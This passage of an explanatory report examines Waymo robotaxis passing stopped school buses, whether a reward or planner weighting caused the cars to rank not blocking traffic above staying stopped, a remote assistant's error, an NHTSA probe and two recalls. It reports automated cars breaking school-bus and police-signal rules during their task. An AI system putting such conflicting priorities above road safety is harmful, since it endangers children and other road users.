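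The correction stops the system from prioritizing not blocking vehicles over staying stopped for the bus. A rulebook would express this as a ranking that applied whatever the car predicted the bus would do.

The record does not establish whether a reward was at fault. The conflict could have come from a training reward, the weights in a conventional planner or a rule that an engineer wrote. The form's field for the cause is blank, and the form does not mention the training method. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) contains twelve detailed requests, which cover the cars' decisions, design changes and remote assistance. None of them mentions the reward, although a complete answer about causes might include it.

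A later case resulted instead from a remote assistant's error, which no change to a reward would have corrected. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried the assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, though no crash followed.

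In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) includes Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March.

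By the end of that month, Waymo had also issued two recalls on the same day, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed motorway lanes, and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Waymo has suspended motorway driving. Its published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it would not have included a crash in those lanes.
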